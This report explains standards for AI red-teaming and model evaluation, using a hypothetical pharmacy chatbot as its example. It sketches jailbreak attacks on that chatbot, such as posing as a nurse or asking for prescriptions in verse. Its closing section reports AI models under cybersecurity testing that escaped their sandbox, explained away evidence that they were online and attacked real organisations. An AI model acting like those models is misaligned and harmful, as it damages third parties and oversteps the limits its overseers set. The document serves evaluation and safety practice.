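# Standards for AI red-teaming and model evaluation, and the generative-AI risk management profile

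## What red-teaming, model evaluation and risk profiles are

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large datasets and produce text, images, sound or video. The organisations that build, buy or oversee these models test them to learn what they can do and how they go wrong. For years each tester chose its own methods, and often its own vocabulary, so two results with the same name could come from quite different tests. Since 2023, government institutes and standards bodies have been trying to write down common practice. Their documents cover red-teaming, model evaluation more broadly, and risk profiles, which treat testing as one of several things an organisation does to limit risk.

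### Two ways to test a chatbot

Model evaluation is any planned measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves. AI red-teaming is a structured form of evaluation in which people, or other AI systems, try to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. The name comes from military exercises, and later computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. Its staff write 500 questions with known answers, run them through the chatbot and find that it gets 94% right. This test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The chain then gives six people a week to try to make the chatbot misbehave. One of them poses as a nurse and gets it to recommend a dangerous dose. Another finds that it will reveal a stranger's prescriptions if he asks for them in the form of a poem.

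The benchmark estimates how often the chain's chatbot gives an honest customer a wrong answer, which can't be worked out from the red team's list of ways to make it leak prescriptions. The chain also needs that list, because a chatbot that handles ordinary questions well can still leak prescriptions. If the six people on the red team had found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence of safety, because they could try only so much in a week.

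The chain might now add a filter that blocks questions about other people's prescriptions. This filter is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring accounts for suspicious activity. Whether the filter is good enough depends on who will attack it, so the chain needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, their skill, access and resources, and their goal. A bored teenager with a phone and a data thief with stolen logins and a script that sends ten thousand messages a night call for very different threat models, and a red team that imitates only the teenager will miss most of what the thief could do.

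In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, complained that practitioners were using "red-teaming" for many distinct techniques. They wanted NIST to define and distinguish the types. They also wanted guidance on threat modelling because, they argued, testers need it to decide which red-teaming to do first.

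### The AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

Testing is only one part of handling risk. The American framework for the whole job is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets the policies, responsibilities and working habits it needs to handle risk from any AI system.
- **Map:** it works out what a particular system is for, whom the system affects and what could go wrong.
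- **Measure:** it tests and tracks those risks, and most red-teaming and evaluation belongs here.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to treat first, acts on them and keeps watch after release.

NIST applies Govern to every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. Each function has categories and fairly concrete subcategories. Under Measure 1.3, for instance, independent assessors take part in regular assessments. Manage 4.1 covers plans for monitoring a system after deployment, including how to respond to incidents and retire the system.

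The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is deliberately general so that organisations of any size in any sector can use it, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a company that trains a language model will need different things from it. Profiles adapt the framework to such differences. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), the best-known profile, defines a profile as "an implementation of the AI RMF functions, categories, and subcategories" for a particular setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources.

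NIST classes the Generative AI Profile as cross-sectoral, meaning that it covers a technology or activity across industries. It describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions to address them. NIST is also developing a profile for a single field, critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it in April 2026, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### Executive Order 14110

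NIST developed the Generative AI Profile in response to Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a) of the order directed NIST to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI and to establish guidelines that would enable developers to carry out red-teaming tests. The guidelines were meant especially for "dual-use foundation models", roughly the large general-purpose models that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. The order defined red-teaming as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation.

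NIST met the first request on schedule. It released a draft of the profile in April 2024 and the final version on 26 July, 270 days after the order, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

The red-teaming request has had a thinner result. In its own account of the work, NIST grouped this task with two neighbouring ones, on capability benchmarks and on test environments, and listed four products against all three:

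- a first draft of guidelines on managing misuse risk (AI 800-1)
- Dioptra, a free software package that measures how far an attack degrades an AI system's performance
- ARIA, a programme for testing AI in realistic social settings
- a generative-AI evaluation challenge

Of these documents, AI 800-1 comes closest to being a red-teaming manual, but its subject is everything a developer might do to prevent deliberate misuse, of which testing is only part. Its second draft, which NIST announced on 15 January 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk.

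Five days later, President Trump revoked the order. That ended the instruction to NIST but did not withdraw what NIST had already published. The Generative AI Profile is still on NIST's website, and AI 800-1 is still a draft.

The revocation may not explain why NIST still has no separate guideline on red-teaming, since the agency kept publishing on evaluation under the new administration. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and promised guidelines for other types of evaluation. In the technical report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse their results. On 24 November 2026, NIST requested comments on draft guidance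 for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Guidelines, standards and laws

Everything from NIST in this report is a guideline, meaning advice that an organisation may follow, adapt or ignore. This includes the AI RMF, which NIST calls a "consensus resource" because more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. Wide consultation gives the document credibility, but NIST wrote it and decided what to include.

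Members of a standards body develop a consensus standard through a formal procedure of drafting, commenting and voting. Consensus means that no important party has a sustained objection to a substantial point; it does not require unanimity. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating national members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

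In European Union law, a harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements.

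A law binds whether or not anyone has agreed to it. The main example here is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which carries fines for those who break it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) falls between a guideline and a law, because signing is voluntary but signatories can use it to show that they meet duties under the Act.

Voluntary documents can also gain force without legislation. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter says that commitments like those six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A widely used guideline could plausibly have the same effect.

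### Who writes the documents

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. After the 2023 order, it set up a centre for testing advanced AI called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 28 October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

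The second renaming changed little besides the name. The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. They include writing guidelines, making voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluating models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

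Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to heed its findings. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and also lacks direct regulatory powers.

International consensus standards on AI come mostly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint technical committee on information technology run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and its projects include ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red-teaming. In Europe, the recognised standards bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the standards that support the AI Act.

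The last of these bodies is a group of governments. Ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects a narrower focus on the science of evaluation. It has no formal standards procedure, so its publications are guidance. Its *Best Practice* (July 2026) advises outside evaluators on automated tests and builds openly on NIST's draft AI 800-2. The document does not cover red-teaming or uplift studies, which the network said it may address later.

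### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Executive Order 14434 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, so "SI" in NIST's November draft on uplift covers the same systems as "AI" in its older publications. Agencies do not have to change earlier documents, and the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile keep their titles.

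The order also started work on a proposal for a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that federal wording may diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

### The main documents

| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
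| AI RMF 1.0 (NIST AI 100-1) | January 2023 | Final, voluntary; revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Final, voluntary |
| Misuse-risk guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) | January 2025 | Second public draft |
| Automated benchmark practices (NIST AI 800-2) | January 2026 | Initial public draft |
| Statistical models for evaluation (NIST AI 800-3) | February 2026 | Final technical report |
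| Critical-infrastructure profile (NIST) | April 2026 (concept note) | In preparation |
| Uplift-study guidance (NIST) | November 2026 | Draft, open for comment |
| Automated evaluation best practice (international network) | July 2026 | Final, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red-teaming | None yet | In preparation |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | July 2025 | Final, voluntary to sign |
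| AI Act (EU) | 2024 | Binding; duties apply in stages |

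## Choosing the kind of test that answers the question

The pharmacy chain would need other tests to answer the questions about its chatbot that its benchmark and red team leave open. An uplift study would show whether the chatbot makes people better at forging prescriptions. A field test, in which ordinary people use the system in realistic conditions, would show what customers do with the advice they get.

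| Question | Test | Main cost | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone make the system do this? | Red-teaming | Skilled people's time, and sometimes computing | How often the failure happens in ordinary use, or that no other failure exists |
| How often does the system get this right? | Automated benchmark | Writing and checking the tasks; each further run is fairly cheap | How the system handles different tasks, or a determined attacker |
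| Does the system make people better at this task? | Uplift study | Recruiting people to work with and without AI, and grading their work | The effect on people with other skills, or of a later model |
| What happens when people use the system normally? | Field test | Recruiting users, then reading and rating what happened | Rare failures, attacks, or what the same people would have done without the system |

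A benchmark is usually the easiest of these to repeat, because a computer can run the same tasks on every new version. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that organisations short of time or money increasingly rely on benchmarks when they buy or deploy AI. NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends them for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well where the right answer is a matter of opinion or a person takes part in the task. In a comment on that draft, Princeton University scholars reported preliminary findings from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. The findings are consistent with a growing number of reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than their benchmark scores suggest.

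The cost of red-teaming is harder to estimate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, most run by AI companies. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies kept red-teaming for six or seven months before release. No organizer published the full cost of its exercise, so an outside group could not easily tell whether it could afford to do the same.

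Uplift studies and field tests both need people to use the system, but a field test usually has no comparison group. If 30% of the volunteers in a field test managed to forge a prescription, the chain wouldn't know how many could have done it with a search engine. However, field tests can pick up effects that benchmarks miss. *Reality Check* (2025), a position paper, separates first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive, from second-order effects, such as changes in how people behave or work. Benchmarks can capture first-order effects, but second-order effects appear only once people use the system, and a field test that lasts an afternoon will miss most of them.

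### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the chain draws 300 questions at random from those its customers really ask, puts them to the chatbot, and gets no dangerous answer. Let p be the share of all customer questions that would produce one. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time comes from solving

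(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099.

So the chain can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly this bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even with a 1% bound, a chatbot that answers 20,000 questions a day could give up to 200 dangerous answers daily.

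The calculation works only if the test questions have the same mix as the questions the chatbot will face, and an attacker changes that mix. Suppose one customer message in 100,000 is a request, in verse, for someone else's prescription, and the chatbot always complies. A random sample of 300 messages would miss this flaw 99.7% of the time. A thief who has heard about the trick sends only such requests, so the same chatbot that fails on 0.001% of customer messages fails on 100% of the thief's.

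The bound weakens quickly as the attacker's traffic diverges from the customers' traffic. If each message's share of the attacker's traffic is at most k times its share of the customers' traffic, then the failure rate on the attacker's traffic is at most k times the rate on the customers'. If k is 2, the chain's 1% bound becomes 2%. If k is 100, the bound becomes 100%, which rules out nothing. For the thief with the poem, k is 100,000.

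Persistence also helps an attacker. If each message independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a script that sent 10,000 messages in a night would have a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once.

A red team needs only one transcript in which the chatbot leaks a prescription to prove that the flaw exists. But 300 failed attacks would not show that the chatbot fails less than 1% of the time, because the attacks are not a random sample and many will be variations on one idea. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. For the same reason, an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows who attacked and how.

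Evaluators have no settled way to infer an AI system's worst-case behaviour from its average behaviour. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the blog of NIST's testing centre, lists how to distinguish the two as an open problem in AI measurement. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security (NIST, 2026).

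### What counts as red-teaming

People who come from computer security tend to think of red-teaming as playing an adversary with a goal, while many AI developers use the word for any search for harmful output. The difference matters if, for example, an honest customer misspells the name of a drug and the chatbot recommends a fatal dose. Under the broader definition, a red team should find this failure, but a team that imitates data thieves might never look for it.

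Executive Order 14110 left open whether red-teaming had to be adversarial. It said that red teams "most often" use adversarial methods, and its examples of flaws included misuse, discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records that researchers were still asking the question at a workshop four months later. The workshop's first conclusion was that the field needed a functional definition of red-teaming.

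The review by Feffer and colleagues gives the fullest picture of practice at that time. It examined 104 research papers as well as the six exercises, which covered models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The review found no agreed definition of red-teaming. Some exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people can disagree about, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with failures that the reviewers thought nobody would accept, such as leaking private data.

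None of the six exercises led a company to hold back its model, and only half led to published examples of what had gone wrong. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They objected to that use of red-teaming, not to the method itself, which in all six cases had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They found the exercises through news stories and public reports, so the review doesn't cover what the companies did in private, and practice may have changed a good deal since.

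Official definitions still differ. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines red-teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. That covers the fatal dose, but on a literal reading a company's own staff can't red-team its model. In the glossary for its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) defined red-teaming as a test of whether an application keeps to its guardrails when human testers attack or stress it. That definition would include tests by staff but exclude fully automated attacks. In 56 of the 104 papers in the 2024 review, researchers used AI to help generate or judge attacks, or searched for them by algorithm.

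Security vocabulary is becoming more exact. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft published in November, classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. This should help a red team describe the data thief. It is less obvious where the customer who can't spell would fit, because that case has no attacker. Until the definitions converge, a contract that only requires a supplier to "red-team the chatbot" lets the supplier decide whether harm to honest users counts.

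### The TEVV zero draft

NIST has tried to sort out the vocabulary by starting from evaluation as a whole. NIST's *Outline* (2025) is a plan for a "zero draft", a text that NIST prepares and then hands to a standards body as a proposal. Its subject is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and it gives the four words separate meanings:

- Evaluation is the general term. It means using a documented method to judge whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria.
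- Verification is evaluation against a specification. The chain might check that its supplier has delivered a chatbot that answers within two seconds, as the contract requires.
- Validation is evaluation against the intended use, such as whether the chatbot actually helps this chain's customers.
- Testing is one method of evaluation among many: a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic.

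The chain's 500-question benchmark is clearly testing in this sense. A red team that improvises its attacks is doing evaluation, but it is hard to call that testing because nobody could repeat the procedure exactly. NIST acknowledged that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with how other fields use the term, and said the draft would try to avoid such inconsistencies.

The outline leaves nearly all methods to an appendix because they are so varied and some are immature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected and asked NIST to make adversarial evaluation a foundation of the standard. NIST was more concerned with how organisations set their objectives. If the chain defined "security" as the security of the model alone, for example, its findings would not cover the surrounding servers and databases, however good the tests were.

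NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee, SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV document as an outline, although a companion draft on AI documentation had already gone out for public comment.

### One system through the TEVV-Athlon stages

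NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a more practical method for designing an assessment of one particular system. The framework, NIST AI 200-2, is an initial public draft, and comments closed on 6 October. An organisation builds its assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

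*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST put chatbots, including one that planned meals, through three kinds of test. The pilot illustrates the stages only approximately, because NIST ran it before publishing the framework.

In the first stage, an organisation decides what it needs to know. Here the question was whether the meal planner respected people's dietary restrictions and other preferences. NIST used this harmless subject as a stand-in for other risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.

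The second stage turns the question into tests and measures. NIST wrote eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, a person with nut allergies and a coeliac patient. Red-teamers had to get the meal planner to put forbidden ingredients in a recipe, or to withhold a recipe it should have given. Field testers planned a meal to suit themselves. Annotators would then judge the conversations, and the human testers would fill in questionnaires.

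In the third stage, the organisation runs the tests. Annotators reviewed 508 conversations across the whole pilot, and NIST turned their answers and the questionnaires into risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. This meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 with the red-teamers and 2.80 in the field test.

The last stage is to interpret those numbers. Oddly, the meal planner did worse on ordinary-looking prompts than under attack, possibly because the fixed prompts kept adding strict diets, whereas many field testers may not have had one. If so, we can't infer much about coeliac customers from the 2.80. The field testers' own ratings were also lower (2.03) than the annotators' ratings of field tests (3.56), perhaps because people don't always notice the wrong ingredient in a recipe. The questionnaire asked testers how likely they were to cook the meal, which doesn't measure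 what happened when they did.

The annotators had trouble too. In their first round of judgements across the pilot, before calibration, they could not tell in 111 of 741 cases whether the chatbot had broken a guardrail. A hospital dietitian thinking of recommending this meal planner to coeliac patients should probably go back to the second stage and write many more prompts about gluten.

According to Marks, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the supplier tuned the meal planner on those eight prompts, its score would improve, but its advice about other meals might not. NIST therefore recommends combining several kinds of evaluation and testing in real-world conditions.

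### One standard or two

CISA makes the best case for a single standard. It treats red-teaming as a part of TEVV, which software engineers have used for more than four decades, and it wants AI evaluators to build on that experience. The tests also depend on one another. Once a red team has found that the chatbot leaks prescriptions in reply to a poem, the chain can write 500 such poems and use them as a benchmark to measure how often its new filter fails. If the red team and the benchmark team followed separate standards, with different terms and ways of describing the system, a buyer with both reports might not be able to tell whether they covered the same version.

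The case for separate benchmark and red-teaming standards is that rules that improve one kind of test can ruin the other. A benchmark needs fixed tasks so that everyone measures the same thing, but a red team confined to fixed tasks would stop finding anything new. Publishing a benchmark's methods lets other people check the result, but a complete red-team report could serve as a manual for attackers. The two kinds of test also involve different people and skills. Gruetzemacher (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, traced red-teaming to the cybersecurity community and benchmarks to machine-learning research.

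Commenting on NIST's TEVV outline, Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and datasets, praised NIST for not prescribing methods but objected that the draft framed evaluation exclusively in terms of TEVV. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, asked in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for distinct guidance on general-purpose AI that would extend the established testing standards without replacing them.

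The strongest arguments for one standard concern vocabulary, objectives and the description of the system, while the strongest arguments for two concern method. Together they favour a common standard with a separate document for each kind of test. NIST's drafts already suggest this structure, since the TEVV outline mostly leaves out methods, AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, and a separate draft covers uplift.

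The riskiest part of a common standard would be its rule on repeatability. If buyers start to demand "testing" in NIST's strict sense, an open-ended red team may not count, and suppliers will have a reason to drop it. A better rule would require the red team to make its findings repeatable, even though the search that led to them can't be repeated. For example, if a tester thinks of making a request in verse, anyone with access to the same version of the chatbot can send it the same poem.

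## Planning a red-team exercise

A red team can't script all its attacks in advance, but the organisation that commissions it should settle nine things in writing before the exercise starts: the objective, the threat model, the exact system and version, the level of access, the team, the time and budget, the rules of conduct, the conditions for stopping, and who receives the findings. If the pharmacy chain asked its supplier to red-team the chatbot without settling any of these, the supplier could give two of its own engineers an afternoon to test last month's version, with the prescription filter at its strictest setting, and truthfully report that they found no leaks.

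### ISO/IEC 42119-7 and its neighbours

No international standard yet requires such a plan. The closest is an ISO/IEC project, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which will give guidance on red-teaming for all types of AI system. Its published scope covers terminology; choosing risks, objectives and attack routes; planning and running an exercise; reporting the findings; and fitting red-teaming into a system's life cycle. Most of the nine decisions would fall under objectives and planning, but the scope doesn't list them individually, so a buyer can't yet cite the document to require them.

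ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, the start of preparatory work, and lists no later stage. The project will produce a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing and it is too early for a full international standard.

According to the scope, the methods will align "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series of software testing standards. The series describes testing at three levels. The company sets a testing policy for all its projects. A test manager plans, monitors and closes the testing for each project. Testers prepare the environment, run the tests and record what goes wrong. A red-team plan belongs mainly to the test manager's level, though company policy might fix some of it, such as the rules on customer data.

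Like the red-teaming document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is a technical specification, but it is already published. It explains how to apply the 29119 series to AI. The tester first identifies the system's risks, then chooses tests to suit them. The series covers both scripted and unscripted testing, so an improvised red-team exercise can count as testing under it, unlike in NIST's TEVV outline. A company that wants to follow a published ISO/IEC document today can take its process and paperwork from Part 2 and add the red-teaming details itself.

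ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover generative AI systems that take text and return text. It will build on part 7, which is also unfinished. Singapore announced the proposal for part 8 in April 2026, according to InDiplomacy (2026). ISO/IEC lists it at stage 20.00 as well, and a working group has a draft. The proposal limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers.

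The proposal also rules out a minimum number of prompts. A minimum would be easy to check, but a supplier could meet it with a thousand variations on one idea. Without a minimum, whoever writes the plan has to specify in it how much effort is enough.

### From a threat to a test

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) describes a fairly specific way to derive tests from threats. It concerns the deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models, but much of the method would also work for the pharmacy chain.

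A developer starts by forecasting what the planned model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models already on the market. Before training begins, the developer writes a set of threat profiles, which are threat models that also describe how the AI would help and how harm would follow. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a hostile state would make different use of a model that finds software vulnerabilities. The developer then estimates how likely and severe each harm is, compared with what the same people could do using tools they already have.

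The institute recommends breaking each threat into the sequence of tasks that leads to harm. The thief who wants prescriptions from the pharmacy chain has to obtain logins, get the chatbot to reveal other people's records, repeat this thousands of times without setting off an alarm, and find a buyer. Only the two middle tasks involve the chatbot. This gives the red team a goal it can clearly reach or miss, which is to obtain test customer B's prescription while logged in as test customer A.

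The developer then runs two kinds of test. The first measures what the model can do. The institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. The second kind is red-teaming, in which a team with adequate resources tries to get past the safeguards and reach a set goal in realistic conditions. The plan also needs a measure of success.

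The real goal is often illegal or too dangerous to attempt, so the team tries a substitute. The institute requires the substitute to be at least as easy as the real goal. If skilled testers can't extract an invented prescription from a lightly protected test account, a thief will probably struggle with the real accounts. But if the test account is better protected than the real ones, the testers' failure is very weak evidence that the real accounts are secure. An easy substitute produces false alarms, which a second, more realistic test can identify.

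The weakness of this method is that it directs testers towards harms somebody has already imagined. The institute recommends updating the profiles as new research comes in, but that won't help much during a two-week exercise, so it makes sense to keep some of the team's time free for open-ended search. The exercise also needs a separate objective for the customer who misspells a drug's name, because AI 800-1 doesn't cover accidental harm.

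Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025 (U.S. AI Safety Institute, *Guidelines*, 2024). NIST has not published a final version, so an organisation that follows AI 800-1 is using a draft that is almost two years old.

### The version and the level of access

The plan should identify the exact system being tested. It should record the model's version number as well as its hidden instructions, filters and tools, because the same model can behave differently when any of those three change. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the chain should ask it to freeze the version during the exercise.

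Deciding what access red-teamers should have is harder. If they use the public website, as a customer would, and the chatbot refuses all 200 of their requests for a convincing forged prescription, the test can't show whether the model is unable to produce a good forgery or is able to but refuses. If it is able, one new trick for getting past the refusals could give a forger a usable document.

Testing with the safeguards removed shows what the model can do, and therefore how much depends on the safeguards. It also saves the testers from spending most of their week getting past refusals. But it doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to beat, which is what the chain needs to know about a chatbot already on its website. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of the finished product. It also advises developers to find the lowest level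 of access at which the red team succeeds, from ordinary use to possession of the model's code and parameters.

The US government has negotiated for access that few customers can demand from a supplier. In May 2026, NIST's testing centre, now called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reports.

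The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a government biologist can use knowledge that companies aren't allowed to see. This should make the test more realistic, but outsiders can't examine the method, so they have to take more of the result on trust.

If a plan calls for testing a model with "safeguards removed", it should list what the developer has switched off and what remains. In the cybersecurity tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. The two kinds of model would probably refuse different requests.

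### The team and its time

NIST's Generative AI Profile distinguishes four types of red team:

- **General public:** ordinary users try the system and bring their own experience to it. This tends to work better with a large group.
- **Expert:** specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity look for failures that a layperson would miss.
- **Combined:** experts and members of the public work together, which helps when specialists are scarce. The experts might check or improve prompts that the public has written.
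- **Human and AI:** people work with a generative model that helps to produce attacks. This can cost less than using people alone, and may bring out different kinds of harm.

The pharmacy chain could use all four. A pharmacist can recognize a dangerous dose, and a customer knows how people describe their tablets. Once a person had come up with a successful poem, an AI model could turn it into a thousand variants overnight.

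In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), researchers at the non-profit institute Data & Society drew on 26 interviews and three red-teaming events to argue that the public should have a wider role in evaluating AI than attacking systems that companies have already built. A study of this size and kind can't establish which type of team finds the most failures, but it gives planners good reason to ask who chooses the objectives. If the chain invites patients only after it has settled the list of harms, they may find more examples of harms it already feared and have no obvious way to report others.

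The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing red-team members for their ability to achieve the exercise's goal. It also lists independence from the developer, a range of perspectives, and freedom from conflicting incentives. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason not to look too hard for problems beforehand. The institute therefore recommends giving the team incentives to succeed.

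A red team's biggest disadvantage compared with the attackers it imitates is usually time. Six testers working for a week have about 240 hours between them, while a gang can spend months. The institute recommends comparing the two and making up the difference in other ways. For example, the chain could give its testers logins so that they don't spend three days trying to steal them. It could also show them the filter's rules, or split a long attack into stages and let them start halfway through. The report should state any gap that remains.

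### When the test itself causes harm

Some exercises use an AI agent as the attacker, either as part of the red team or to measure its hacking ability. Such an agent can do real damage. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed some transcripts.

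All four cases occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although the prompts stated that they had no access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. One model targeted a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour.

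In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. After a closer look, it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack on the real company, the model involved went ahead much less often. The model that uploaded the package stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real became unmistakable. A clear written scope is therefore worth having because it may prevent an incident with some models, but it can't replace a closed connection.

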